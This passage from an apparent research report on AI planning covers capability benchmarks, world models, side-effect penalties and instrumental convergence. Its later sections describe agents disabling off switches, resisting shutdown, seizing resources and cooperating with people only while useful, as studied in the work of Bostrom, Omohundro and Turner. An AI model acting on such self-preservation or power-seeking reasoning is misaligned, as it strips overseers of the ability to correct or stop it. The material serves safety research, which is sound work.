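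*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review's account, reports continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgement. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so progress in coding and mathematics may not carry over to choosing a research direction.

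### Performance on messier work

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on its own researchers' tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they still struggle to plan experiments and exercise research judgement. OpenAI's researchers also seldom used agents for high-level planning between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

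The technology writer Ramez Naam considers such data a better guide than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and, after correcting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a company's own specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a three- to fourfold gap.

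A system with a 16-minute horizon can also succeed on almost half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, because the horizon depends heavily on the reliability required. If we place OpenAI's two October success rates at the middle of their time ranges on a logarithmic scale and fit the curve given above, the 50% horizon is about 2 hours 13 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is probably luck, since the curve is fitted to only two points. Someone who can check the work and discard failures may get value from a 50% success rate, while an unsupervised agent that can do lasting damage needs a rate far above 80%.

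Business simulations test whether an agent can stay on course over a long period. In Vending-Bench, by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. In the original 2025 study, every model had some runs that collapsed, for instance because the model misread a delivery date and then made escalating, irrelevant complaints. A later version simulates a year and starts the model with $500. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished this version with about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

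Tests of causal reasoning about physical scenes also show weaknesses. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) measures how well models judge whether an action is possible in a scene, what effects it would have, and how steps fit together. On its multiple-choice questions, the large general model Kimi K2.5 averaged 33.5%, less than the 38.3% of RoboBrain-2.5, a much smaller model built for robots. ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro reached 39.7%. *Plan-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, tested 28 models that process both images and text on 699 questions about space, time and multi-step plans. The best scored 75.0%, and misleading evidence easily led models to wrong answers. A system that plans well from a written description may therefore plan badly from a camera image.

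### Systems built around a world model

Language models acquire whatever world model they have as a by-product of training. Other systems are built with one, and Zhu distinguishes two main ways of using it. The planner can try out actions in the model each time it has to decide, or practise in the model beforehand and learn a policy from the simulated experience.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It predicts an abstract summary of the next scene instead of every pixel, which saves computation on details that don't matter for the task. In laboratories absent from its training data, it controlled robot arms that picked up objects and put them down. It planned by searching for movements that it predicted would bring the scene closer to a picture of the goal.

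Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the Dreamer systems, which practise inside their own world models. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long chain of preparatory steps, without any human examples. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of people playing and then practised only inside its world model. It found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its attempts in the real game, though it had never played there before.

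Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a scene that a user or an agent can explore in real time. It has no goal of its own, so it is a world model without a planner. Its scenes stayed consistent for a few minutes, which is far too short to rehearse most real-world projects.

Language models can also serve as simulators. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes how researchers from Microsoft and several universities had models predict how an environment would change after each action. In a text-based household, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state correctly 77% of the time after seeing three examples. Two much smaller models exceeded 99% after training on records of the same environment, but reached only about 70% in a set of narrative puzzles.

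Prediction errors add up over a long plan, as does the risk of failure over a chain of subgoals, although many errors are harmless in practice. The researchers also tested whether plans made in the simulator worked in the real environment. In structured settings such as the household, these plans succeeded more than 90% as often as plans made by acting directly in the real environment. In a simulated online shop, they succeeded about 70% as often, rising to nearly 100% when the simulation started from real observations.

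### Why the best plan is out of reach

Better training can reduce prediction errors, but some obstacles to perfect planning would remain. One is the number of possible situations. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. The computer scientist Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete for a standard class of formal problems, which means that every known method takes exponentially long on the hardest cases. For some problems that involve uncertainty, hidden states and no time limit, no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough plan exists.

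These results concern the worst cases, and a planner can avoid many of them by accepting a good plan instead of the best one. In the block-stacking puzzle, finding the shortest plan is hard, but putting every block on the table and then building the required towers always works. Corrêa and colleagues often saw Gemini 3.1 Pro do this. They note that conventional planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan.

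The philosopher John Pollock argued in 2006 that outside small problems, the best plan may not be defined. He pointed out that expected utility can only rank plans of the same scope. Suppose that lunch at a café is worth 5, lunch at home is worth 4 and posting a letter is worth 3. "Lunch at home and post the letter" scores 7 and beats "lunch at the café", but the sensible choice is to do both the café lunch and the letter, which scores 8. To avoid such mistakes, the planner would have to compare plans that cover everything it will ever do, in all circumstances. Pollock thought that no real agent could construct such plans, and that there might be no best one, since adding another worthwhile activity could always improve a plan. He proposed that an agent should instead keep one overall plan and change it whenever it finds an improvement.

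Part of this argument does not apply when the horizon is fixed and the set of actions is finite, because a best policy then exists, even if nobody can find it. The choice rule at the start of the report assumes such a situation. Without a fixed horizon, a best policy may not exist. For example, if an investment grows every day and pays out only when the planner stops, stopping tomorrow is always better than stopping today, so a planner that follows this reasoning never collects anything.

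### Why the world is hard to predict

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every D days, a forecast stays useful for

T = D × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days and the forecast remains useful until the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about 20 days, and measurements a thousand times more precise would only extend it to about 40. The atmosphere is even less predictable because errors at small scales grow faster, and meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day weather at roughly two weeks. Beyond that, a perfect planner could give accurate probabilities but could not predict which day it will rain. It can often manage without knowing by adjusting its plan along the way, as a sailor adjusts to the wind.

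Other knowledge exists but is scattered among many people. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner cannot collect what individuals know about their particular circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. Prices convey some of this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why it is scarce. Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words, as when an experienced mechanic hears that an engine is about to fail.

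An AI system that reads millions of messages and sensor readings could gather far more information than a planning office in Hayek's day. But people may conceal what they know, and they often discover what they want only when they face a choice. Hayek's argument that planners can't gather the knowledge scattered across an economy is weaker against an AI system that pursues its own goal within a market than against one that tries to run the whole economy, because a system within a market can use prices, as any company does, without knowing what caused them.

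A planner is part of the world it predicts. It cannot hold a complete copy of a world that includes its own computers, so it has to simplify. Its predictions can also change what happens. Suppose a traffic system announces that a share x of drivers will take the coastal road. Drivers avoid the road they expect to be crowded, so the actual share is 0.9 − 0.8x. If the system announces 20%, then 74% take the road. Only an announcement of 50% comes true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists in cases like this if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. No such forecast exists for an opponent who learns the prediction and always does the opposite. A planner facing such an opponent may have to keep its predictions secret or randomise its own behaviour.

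### How search exploits errors in the model

A planner with an imperfect model also tends to overestimate the value of the plan it chooses, and the overestimate grows as it compares more plans. Suppose many plans each have a true value of 10, and the planner's estimate of each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average results are as follows.

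| Plans compared | Estimated value of the chosen plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.7 | 10 |

Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one belongs to the plan whose value was overestimated the most. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision-making, named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Because every plan in this example is equally good, the chosen plan falls short of its estimate but is no worse than the others.

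A planner that compares more plans can make worse choices if its model is less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose familiar plans are worth 10, and the planner's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. Unfamiliar plans are worth only 8, but the planner knows less about them, so its estimates have a standard deviation of 4. If it compares one plan of each kind, it picks the familiar one 69% of the time and gets an average value of about 9.4. If it compares 100 of each, the highest estimate averages 12.5 for familiar plans and 18 for unfamiliar ones. The planner then almost always picks an unfamiliar plan and gets 8. The longer search makes the outcome worse because it selects plans whose value the model greatly overestimates.

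A planner can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind:

corrected estimate = m + (estimate − m) × V / (V + N)

Here m is the average true value of such plans, V is the variance of their true values and N is the variance of the errors. In the example, all familiar plans have the same true value, so V is zero and the corrected estimate is 10. The corrected estimate for every unfamiliar plan is 8, so the planner chooses correctly. But the correction requires knowing how unreliable the model is for plans unlike any the planner has tried, and a learned model can give wrong predictions with high confidence for those plans. Replanning helps if the error shows up early enough to change course. A perfect planner would not have this problem because its model has no errors to exploit.

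### Whether the limits remove the risk

Even if no planner can be perfect, the usual argument is that a very capable one could still be dangerous, because it only needs an advantage over the people it deals with. Those people face the same limits, often more severely. Perfect play in chess takes exponential time as the board grows, but chess programs have beaten the best humans since the 1990s without playing perfectly. Similarly, Astra used about half as many actions as a typical person on ARC-AGI-3 without having to find the shortest solution to each level.

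Better planning gives an AI system little advantage where the outcome is mostly chance, or where everyone has to wait months for an experiment to finish. In a contest over the politics of the next 50 years, an AI planner that thinks a thousand times faster than its rivals might foresee events only slightly further ahead. It would have a much greater advantage in breaking into computer systems, where it can test many ideas quickly and see at once whether they worked. People also start out controlling most of the world's money, machines and institutions, so an AI planner would have to acquire these resources or overcome the people who hold them.

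A planner's limits can also make it more dangerous. A planner with a flawed model and a powerful search tends to choose plans whose dangers its model misses. Its supervisors may not notice these dangers, because they also have to predict what the plan would do. A simple program can check a plan for a formal puzzle, but no such program exists for a plan to reorganise a hospital or a power grid.

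## Side effects that the goal does not mention

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect as any change in the real world that results from carrying out a plan and is not explicitly prescribed by the goal. This is broader than everyday usage because it includes changes that are harmless, helpful, or necessary for the task. A robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs, so the broken eggs are a side effect if the goal mentions only the omelette. Because the definition refers to the world and not to the planner's model, a plan can also have side effects that the planner did not predict.

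Even a planner that perfectly predicts the effects of its actions can cause side effects. If its goal were to cross a room, it would break a vase in its path if the objective gave the vase no value and going around it took slightly longer.

### How goals come to be incomplete

Nobody can list everything that should stay as it is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, compare the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state all the things that an action does not change. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* describes six ways in which a person can end up with a goal that leaves something out:

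1. The person does not realise that the side effect can happen. Someone who sends a robot across a room may not think of the vase in its way.
2. The person misunderstands a term in the model. If the model has a category of small objects, the person may be wrong about how small an object has to be to count.
3. The person does not know that the model has a term for the thing at risk, and so never uses it.
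4. The model has no such term, so the person cannot directly mention the thing even if they foresee the danger.
5. The model wrongly rules the side effect out, and the person relies on it.
6. The person expects the system to fill the gaps with common sense, as a human assistant would.

Several of these mistakes are more likely with a model learned from data, because the person who sets the goal did not write the model. Learned models could also let many people without training use planning systems, and these people would give their instructions in ordinary language.

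But a learned model can also help a planner avoid side effects. Hand-written models for a single task often contain only the facts that matter to that task, so a planner that uses one may be unable to represent a broken vase. A general-purpose model may represent vases, oil stains and locked doors even if the goal doesn't mention them. The planner can then predict many of its side effects and avoid them or ask the user about them. This requires a learning method that retains effects irrelevant to the task, even though an engineer would usually leave them out to keep the model small.

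### Why a better search can make matters worse

Suppose a clinic has ten hours a day to divide between treating patients (x) and maintaining its equipment (y). The true value of a day is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of either activity is worth less than the one before. The clinic's planner has only one goal, to raise x, and it starts from a day with one hour of treatment.

| Treatment (x) | Maintenance (y) | True utility |
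|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A weak planner that stops at seven hours leaves the clinic better off than before. A stronger one that reaches nine hours cancels the whole gain, and one that reaches 9.99 hours does great damage. Early results don't reveal the problem because the incomplete goal and the true one match up to five hours.

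Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. In their model, the world has several attributes that a person values, and utility rises with each of them. A limit on resources restricts how high they can go together. The planner's objective rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The theorem then has two conditions:

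- For every level of utility u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

If both hold, continued optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is. This applies to any objective of this kind and any search method that keeps improving the planner's score towards its maximum.

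Two changes to the clinic example show what each condition does. If the value of a day were x + y, utility would stay at 10 however many hours the planner moved from maintenance to treatment. The first condition would fail because x could rise and y could fall without limit while the total stayed the same. If the law instead required an hour of maintenance a day, the second condition would fail, and utility could not drop below 2.20.

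The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to relax these assumptions, one of which is to hold every omitted attribute constant. Suppose the clinic treats patients for two hours, maintains equipment for five and leaves three unused. A planner that must leave maintenance unchanged can only add the three unused hours to treatment. This brings treatment to five hours and raises utility from 2.30 to 3.22.

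The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. The clinic's manager could ask for more treatment as long as another hour of it is worth more than another hour of maintenance, and stop the planner when the two are equal. This works if the planner acts slowly enough for the manager to react, wastes nothing and does not obstruct the revisions. In the worst case, the planner may sacrifice any amount of something the objective omits for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

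Holding every omitted attribute constant is hard for the same reason that the goal was incomplete in the first place: the designer does not know what they all are. Most of the proposed remedies therefore penalise change in general. They subtract a penalty from the task reward:

score = task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the system will not break a vase to save a second but will still break eggs to make an omelette. The designer must also choose a baseline and a way to measure distance from it, and the experiments show that a poor choice of either can create new bad behaviour.

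### Counting changed facts

The simplest measure counts the facts that differ between the start and the end of the plan, apart from those the goal asked for:

side effects = number of facts f outside the goal for which f(end) ≠ f(start)

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues tested planners that minimise this count. One of their test problems, the Canadian wildlife domain, is a grid in which a robot truck has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil onto every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, but its goal is only to reach the factory.

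An ordinary planner changed 17 facts and blocked all three animal goals. The planner that minimised changes changed 13 and still blocked all three. In another problem, about robots painting floor tiles, minimising changes cut the count from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Counting changes treats every fact as equally important, so four trivial changes count as worse than one that badly affects someone.

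When side effects are measured against the starting state, a planner is penalized for every change, including changes it didn't cause. This gives it a reason to stop other people from changing things. The flaw doesn't appear in classical planning problems, where only the planner acts.

### Keeping states within reach

A broken vase matters more than a moved one because nobody can restore it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build their measure on this difference. Let R(s; z) express how easily the agent can get from state s to state z, from 0 for impossible to 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states z, compared with the baseline state s′:

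d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_z max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room contains two vases, and R is 1 for any state that the agent can still reach and 0 for the rest. Breaking one vase rules out every state in which that vase is whole, which is half of all states, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both leaves a quarter of the states within reach, so the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so once the agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the other.

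The better measure also has a weakness. Breaking a third vase would add only 0.125 and breaking a tenth less than 0.001, although the tenth vase may be as valuable as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people. This would address the weakness but would require asking people what matters.

They compared three baselines on small grid worlds:

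- **The starting state.** In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, a dish of sushi travels towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, many states become unreachable, so the agent took the sushi off the belt. This is interference, a change made only to prevent someone else's change.
- **Inaction**, meaning the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The agent then has no reason to touch the sushi. But in a test where its task was to rescue a vase from a belt, it collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so a whole vase counted as a deviation. The researchers call this offsetting.
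- **Stepwise inaction**, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent pays for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both kinds of behaviour.

Even stepwise inaction works only if doing nothing is harmless. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats makes no state harder to reach than a crash would, so the agent receives no penalty for it. The exact method is also impractical at scale because it requires computing the reachability of every state from every other.

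### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the observation that a mistake in the objective does less harm if the designer can still correct it afterwards. An agent that has wrecked a factory's equipment can't do the right job even once somebody tells it what the right job is. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

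score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, ∅ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, a baseline called stepwise inaction. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. If a shortcut reduces one of those scores to 0, the penalty term is 10/20, or 0.5. When the penalty is weighted by λ = 0.6, a task reward of 1 falls to 0.7, and a slightly slower route that damages nothing becomes the better choice.

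The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designer cares about. In the experiments they were random, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that damage that makes one goal harder to reach usually makes many others harder too, including, with luck, the one the designer forgot to mention.

The method was tested on five small grid worlds and compared with an agent with no penalty and one that used relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

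| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | fails | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Disabling an off switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | passes | fails | passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

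The results in the table depend more on the details of each penalty than on which of the two methods is used. When the researchers gave attainable utility preservation the inaction baseline, it too put the vase back on the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, it blocked the pallet. When it penalised only losses of ability, it disabled the off switch, because staying on is a gain in ability, which this version did not penalise. The researchers expect that relative reachability with their design choices would pass all five tests.

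Off switches are also difficult because disabling one has its effect later. The version of the agent that learned without a model failed this test because it compared outcomes only at the next moment, when it would still be running whether or not it had disabled the switch. The version that passed used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead. A penalty for side effects therefore depends on the world model as much as the plan does.

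Penalizing gains also has a drawback. A planner that cures a disease or builds a bridge changes what it and others can do, and it is penalized for this just as it would be for damage. If λ is too high, the planner does nothing useful. In most of these grid worlds, finishing the task ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished. The designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent begins to work, but this assumes that the agent won't be too cautious in one situation and too bold in another.

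Larger tests have given some support to the approach. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a set of randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells in these worlds grow and die by simple rules, and a small disturbance can spread. With a penalty based on just one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task while avoiding many, but not all, of the side effects.

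### Allowing for future tasks

Krakovna's group later asked why side effects matter at all. Their answer in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. So they add a bonus for being able to carry out a future task that nobody has yet chosen. When the agent finishes its current task in state s, the bonus is

bonus = β Σᵢ F(i) × γ^Nᵢ(s)

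F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it would take from s, and γ is a discount factor below 1. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal. With γ = 0.9, a future task of putting flowers in the vase, three steps away, contributes 0.73 before it is multiplied by F(i). If the vase is broken, the task can never be completed and contributes nothing.

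In this simple form the bonus rewards interference. Food that a person has eaten is not available for future tasks, so the agent gains by taking it away first. The researchers therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default course, such as doing nothing since the start, and has ended up in state s′. The bonus for each task then depends on the slower of the two agents:

bonus = β Σᵢ F(i) × γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

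If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, and the real agent gains nothing by saving it. The researchers prove that in a world without chance, this bonus alone never gives the agent a reason to deviate from the default course. In grid worlds, the version with the reference agent avoided both side effects and interference, while the version without it interfered. A simple reward for reversibility failed whenever the task required an irreversible step.

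They recommend comparing with inaction from the start, which conflicts with the earlier result, and give an example in which the stepwise baseline fails. An agent has to leave a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise version penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the vase stays whole by default, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

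That same baseline made the earlier agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases, the agent restores the world to what it would have been without the agent. People want it to do this with the door but not with the vase, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. Neither baseline captures this distinction, so the designer has to express it elsewhere, for example with a task reward that depends on the vase staying whole.

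### Leaving other people able to act

The measures described so far mostly concern the agent's own abilities. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, so it pays no penalty, but a shorter person can't. Klassen and colleagues therefore count the goals that a plan puts out of reach for others:

blocked goals = Σ w(G, i) × [agent i can no longer reach G after the plan]

The sum runs over a list of goals G that other agents i could have reached at the start. The bracket is 1 if the plan has made the goal unreachable and 0 otherwise, and the weight w can reflect how likely or important the goal is. The starting state is again the baseline, but a change counts against the plan only if it makes one of these goals unreachable.

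In the wildlife domain, the planner that minimised this sum left one animal goal blocked instead of three. One plan that achieves this takes the truck to the factory and cleans a few cells on the way, so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain. However, the raccoon has to take a different path from the one it might have planned. A stricter measure for such cases counts the particular plans that no longer work, and using it also reduced the number from three to one.

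These planners took much longer to run because they in effect have to solve the problem again for every goal on the list. For the wildlife problem, planning time rose from half a second to 38 seconds. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand in these tests. The method does not protect a goal that is missing from the list, and a planner may sacrifice it to save a listed one. The method also accounts only for what others can do after the planner has finished, not while it is working, and only one goal ahead.

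*Be Considerate* (2021) extends the idea to reinforcement learning and covers the future welfare of others as well as their ability to act. Its method also lets a designer weight individuals or groups differently. The designer then has to decide whose options count for more, which a technical measure of impact cannot determine. Klassen and colleagues point out that someone could also reverse the method to restrict other people on purpose.

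Some methods also have the planner ask the user which features of the world are safe to change, and others have it offer several different plans. A user who compares plans may notice a side effect that the model cannot represent, which no automatic penalty could catch. Both approaches take the user's time, and they would take a lot of it for long plans in unfamiliar fields.

### From grid worlds to language-model agents

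Agents built on language models make unrequested changes in environments much larger than gridworlds. A coding agent asked to fix one bug can also delete files, alter settings or break a function that another team relies on. Nobody can list all the states of a company's software, so relative reachability and attainable utility cannot be computed exactly for it.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace its auxiliary goals with overseers. These can be smaller language models or simple rules, each of which scores a proposed action for something like safety or whether it stays within the scope of the task. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The method then adjusts the weight of the penalty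 as the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm that the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, so λ stays steady only if at most one action in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below α even if the situations are chosen to be as difficult as possible, provided that a high enough λ makes the agent safe.

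One test of the method used a modified version of SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, and a strong agent set up to work against its instructions. Weaker overseers kept the agent's rate of violations close to the target. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that record unethical acts, the method substantially reduced violations while the agent kept most of its reward.

This solves one problem with the earlier penalties, which gave the designer no principled way to choose λ. But the guarantee covers only the average rate of harmful actions. One harmful action in 20 may be acceptable when the harm is a clumsy edit that a programmer can reverse, but it would not be when the harm is the deletion of a hospital's records. The method also learns only from harm that has already happened and that someone has noticed.

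### Failures of goal, model and test set-up

When an agent causes damage that nobody asked for, the remedy depends on where the fault lies. Checking whether the planner's model predicted the damage can help locate it. If the model did predict the damage, the fault is in the goal, and the penalties in this section are meant for such cases.

An impact penalty does not prevent damage that the planner's model fails to predict, because the penalty is computed from that model's predictions. The truck in the wildlife domain avoids blocking the animals only because its model includes oil. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider incomplete models inevitable for systems that operate outside controlled settings. A powerful search may even favour plans whose damage the model misses. The remedy is to improve the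 model, watch for unexpected changes while the plan runs, or keep the planner away from things its model does not cover.

Tests can also miss side effects. Standard planning competitions rest on the assumption that the goal covers everything people want and the model contains everything relevant, so a planner can win without anyone learning what else its plans would do. Details of a test's set-up can change the result. In the 2018 grid worlds, agents penalized only for losses of ability relative to the inaction baseline disabled an off switch when being switched off ended the episode. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern does not hold in another test, where an interrupted agent merely gets stuck.

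An agent that has permission to break things in a simulation may follow its instructions and still harm real systems if the test is less isolated than its designers think, for example because someone left a connection open. Adding a penalty to the agent's objective would be the wrong fix, because the same behaviour in a properly isolated simulation would be what the testers asked for. The testers have to close the connection and check before each run that everything the agent can reach belongs to the test.

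## Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Some of the changes a planner makes to the world are side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room, while others are deliberate steps toward its goal. An instrumental goal is something pursued because it helps to reach another goal. Many instrumental goals are specific to one task, such as buying flour for baking, but others, such as having money, help with many tasks. If a good planner would discover these widely useful goals whatever its objective, people could predict some of its behaviour without knowing that objective, and some of that behaviour would bring it into conflict with people.

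### Why different goals share the same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to protect themselves, guard their goals and gather resources unless something explicitly counteracted these tendencies, which he called "basic AI drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that certain instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns because failing to do so would interfere with most of their other plans, and a machine could protect itself for the same kind of reason.

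Bostrom discusses several candidates and qualifies each of them:

- **Self-preservation.** A planner that still exists next year can work on its goal next year. For software that can copy itself, the survival of any particular copy may not matter much.
- **Keeping the same goal.** If someone changes a planner's final goal, its future self will stop working towards the present one. But a planner might change its own goal to win the trust of trading partners, for example by coming to value keeping its promises.
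- **Better thinking and technology.** Both help a planner to get more out of what it has. They also have costs. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain.
- **Resources.** Energy, matter and computing power can serve almost any purpose. The incentive to gather them is weaker for a planner that lacks cheap ways to do so, or whose rivals already hold what is available.

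The other subgoals on this list also give a planner reason to prevent interference, since anyone who can take its resources, rewrite its goal or switch it off is an obstacle. Bostrom concludes that even a superintelligent system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats. It might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, and stop once it expected to produce more without them.

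Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the point about resources mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to them. In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit in one region to get a unit of energy, then use it to restore a spent bit in another. Suppose the agent values an intact bit at 1 in its favourite region and at 0.2 in the region where people live. Each transfer out of the human region then gains 0.8, so the agent continues until it has no more bits to burn or restore. In this model, the agent trades with people only while trading gives it more utility than taking their resources.

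The result depends on the weights. If the human region had the highest weight, the agent would move energy into it. Designers who try to ensure this face the problem of incomplete goals again, because anything the objective omits has a weight of zero. Even if the human region has a high weight, the agent may still rearrange it to suit its own measure of what is good there.

### A theorem about staying on

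These arguments rely on chosen examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what is true for most objectives. They used a standard reinforcement learning model with a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or keep running. If it keeps running, it can move to any of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there. The agent is extremely patient, so only the reward of its final state matters. We do not know its reward function, so we draw the rewards of the four final states (shutdown, A, B and C) independently from the same continuous distribution.

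1. The optimal policy leads to whichever final state has the highest reward.
2. All four rewards come from the same distribution, so each state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest.
3. Shutdown is therefore optimal for a quarter of reward functions, and staying on is optimal for the other three quarters.

With n end states open, the share that favours staying on is n/(n + 1), or about 91% for ten.

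The share also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent has to pass through one intermediate state, with a reward of its own, before it reaches A, B or C. Let γ be the discount factor, which states how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The share of reward functions that favour staying on is then

0.5 + 0.25γ

An agent with a discount factor γ of 0 cares only about the next step and is as likely to favour shutdown as staying on. The probability that it favours staying on rises to 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

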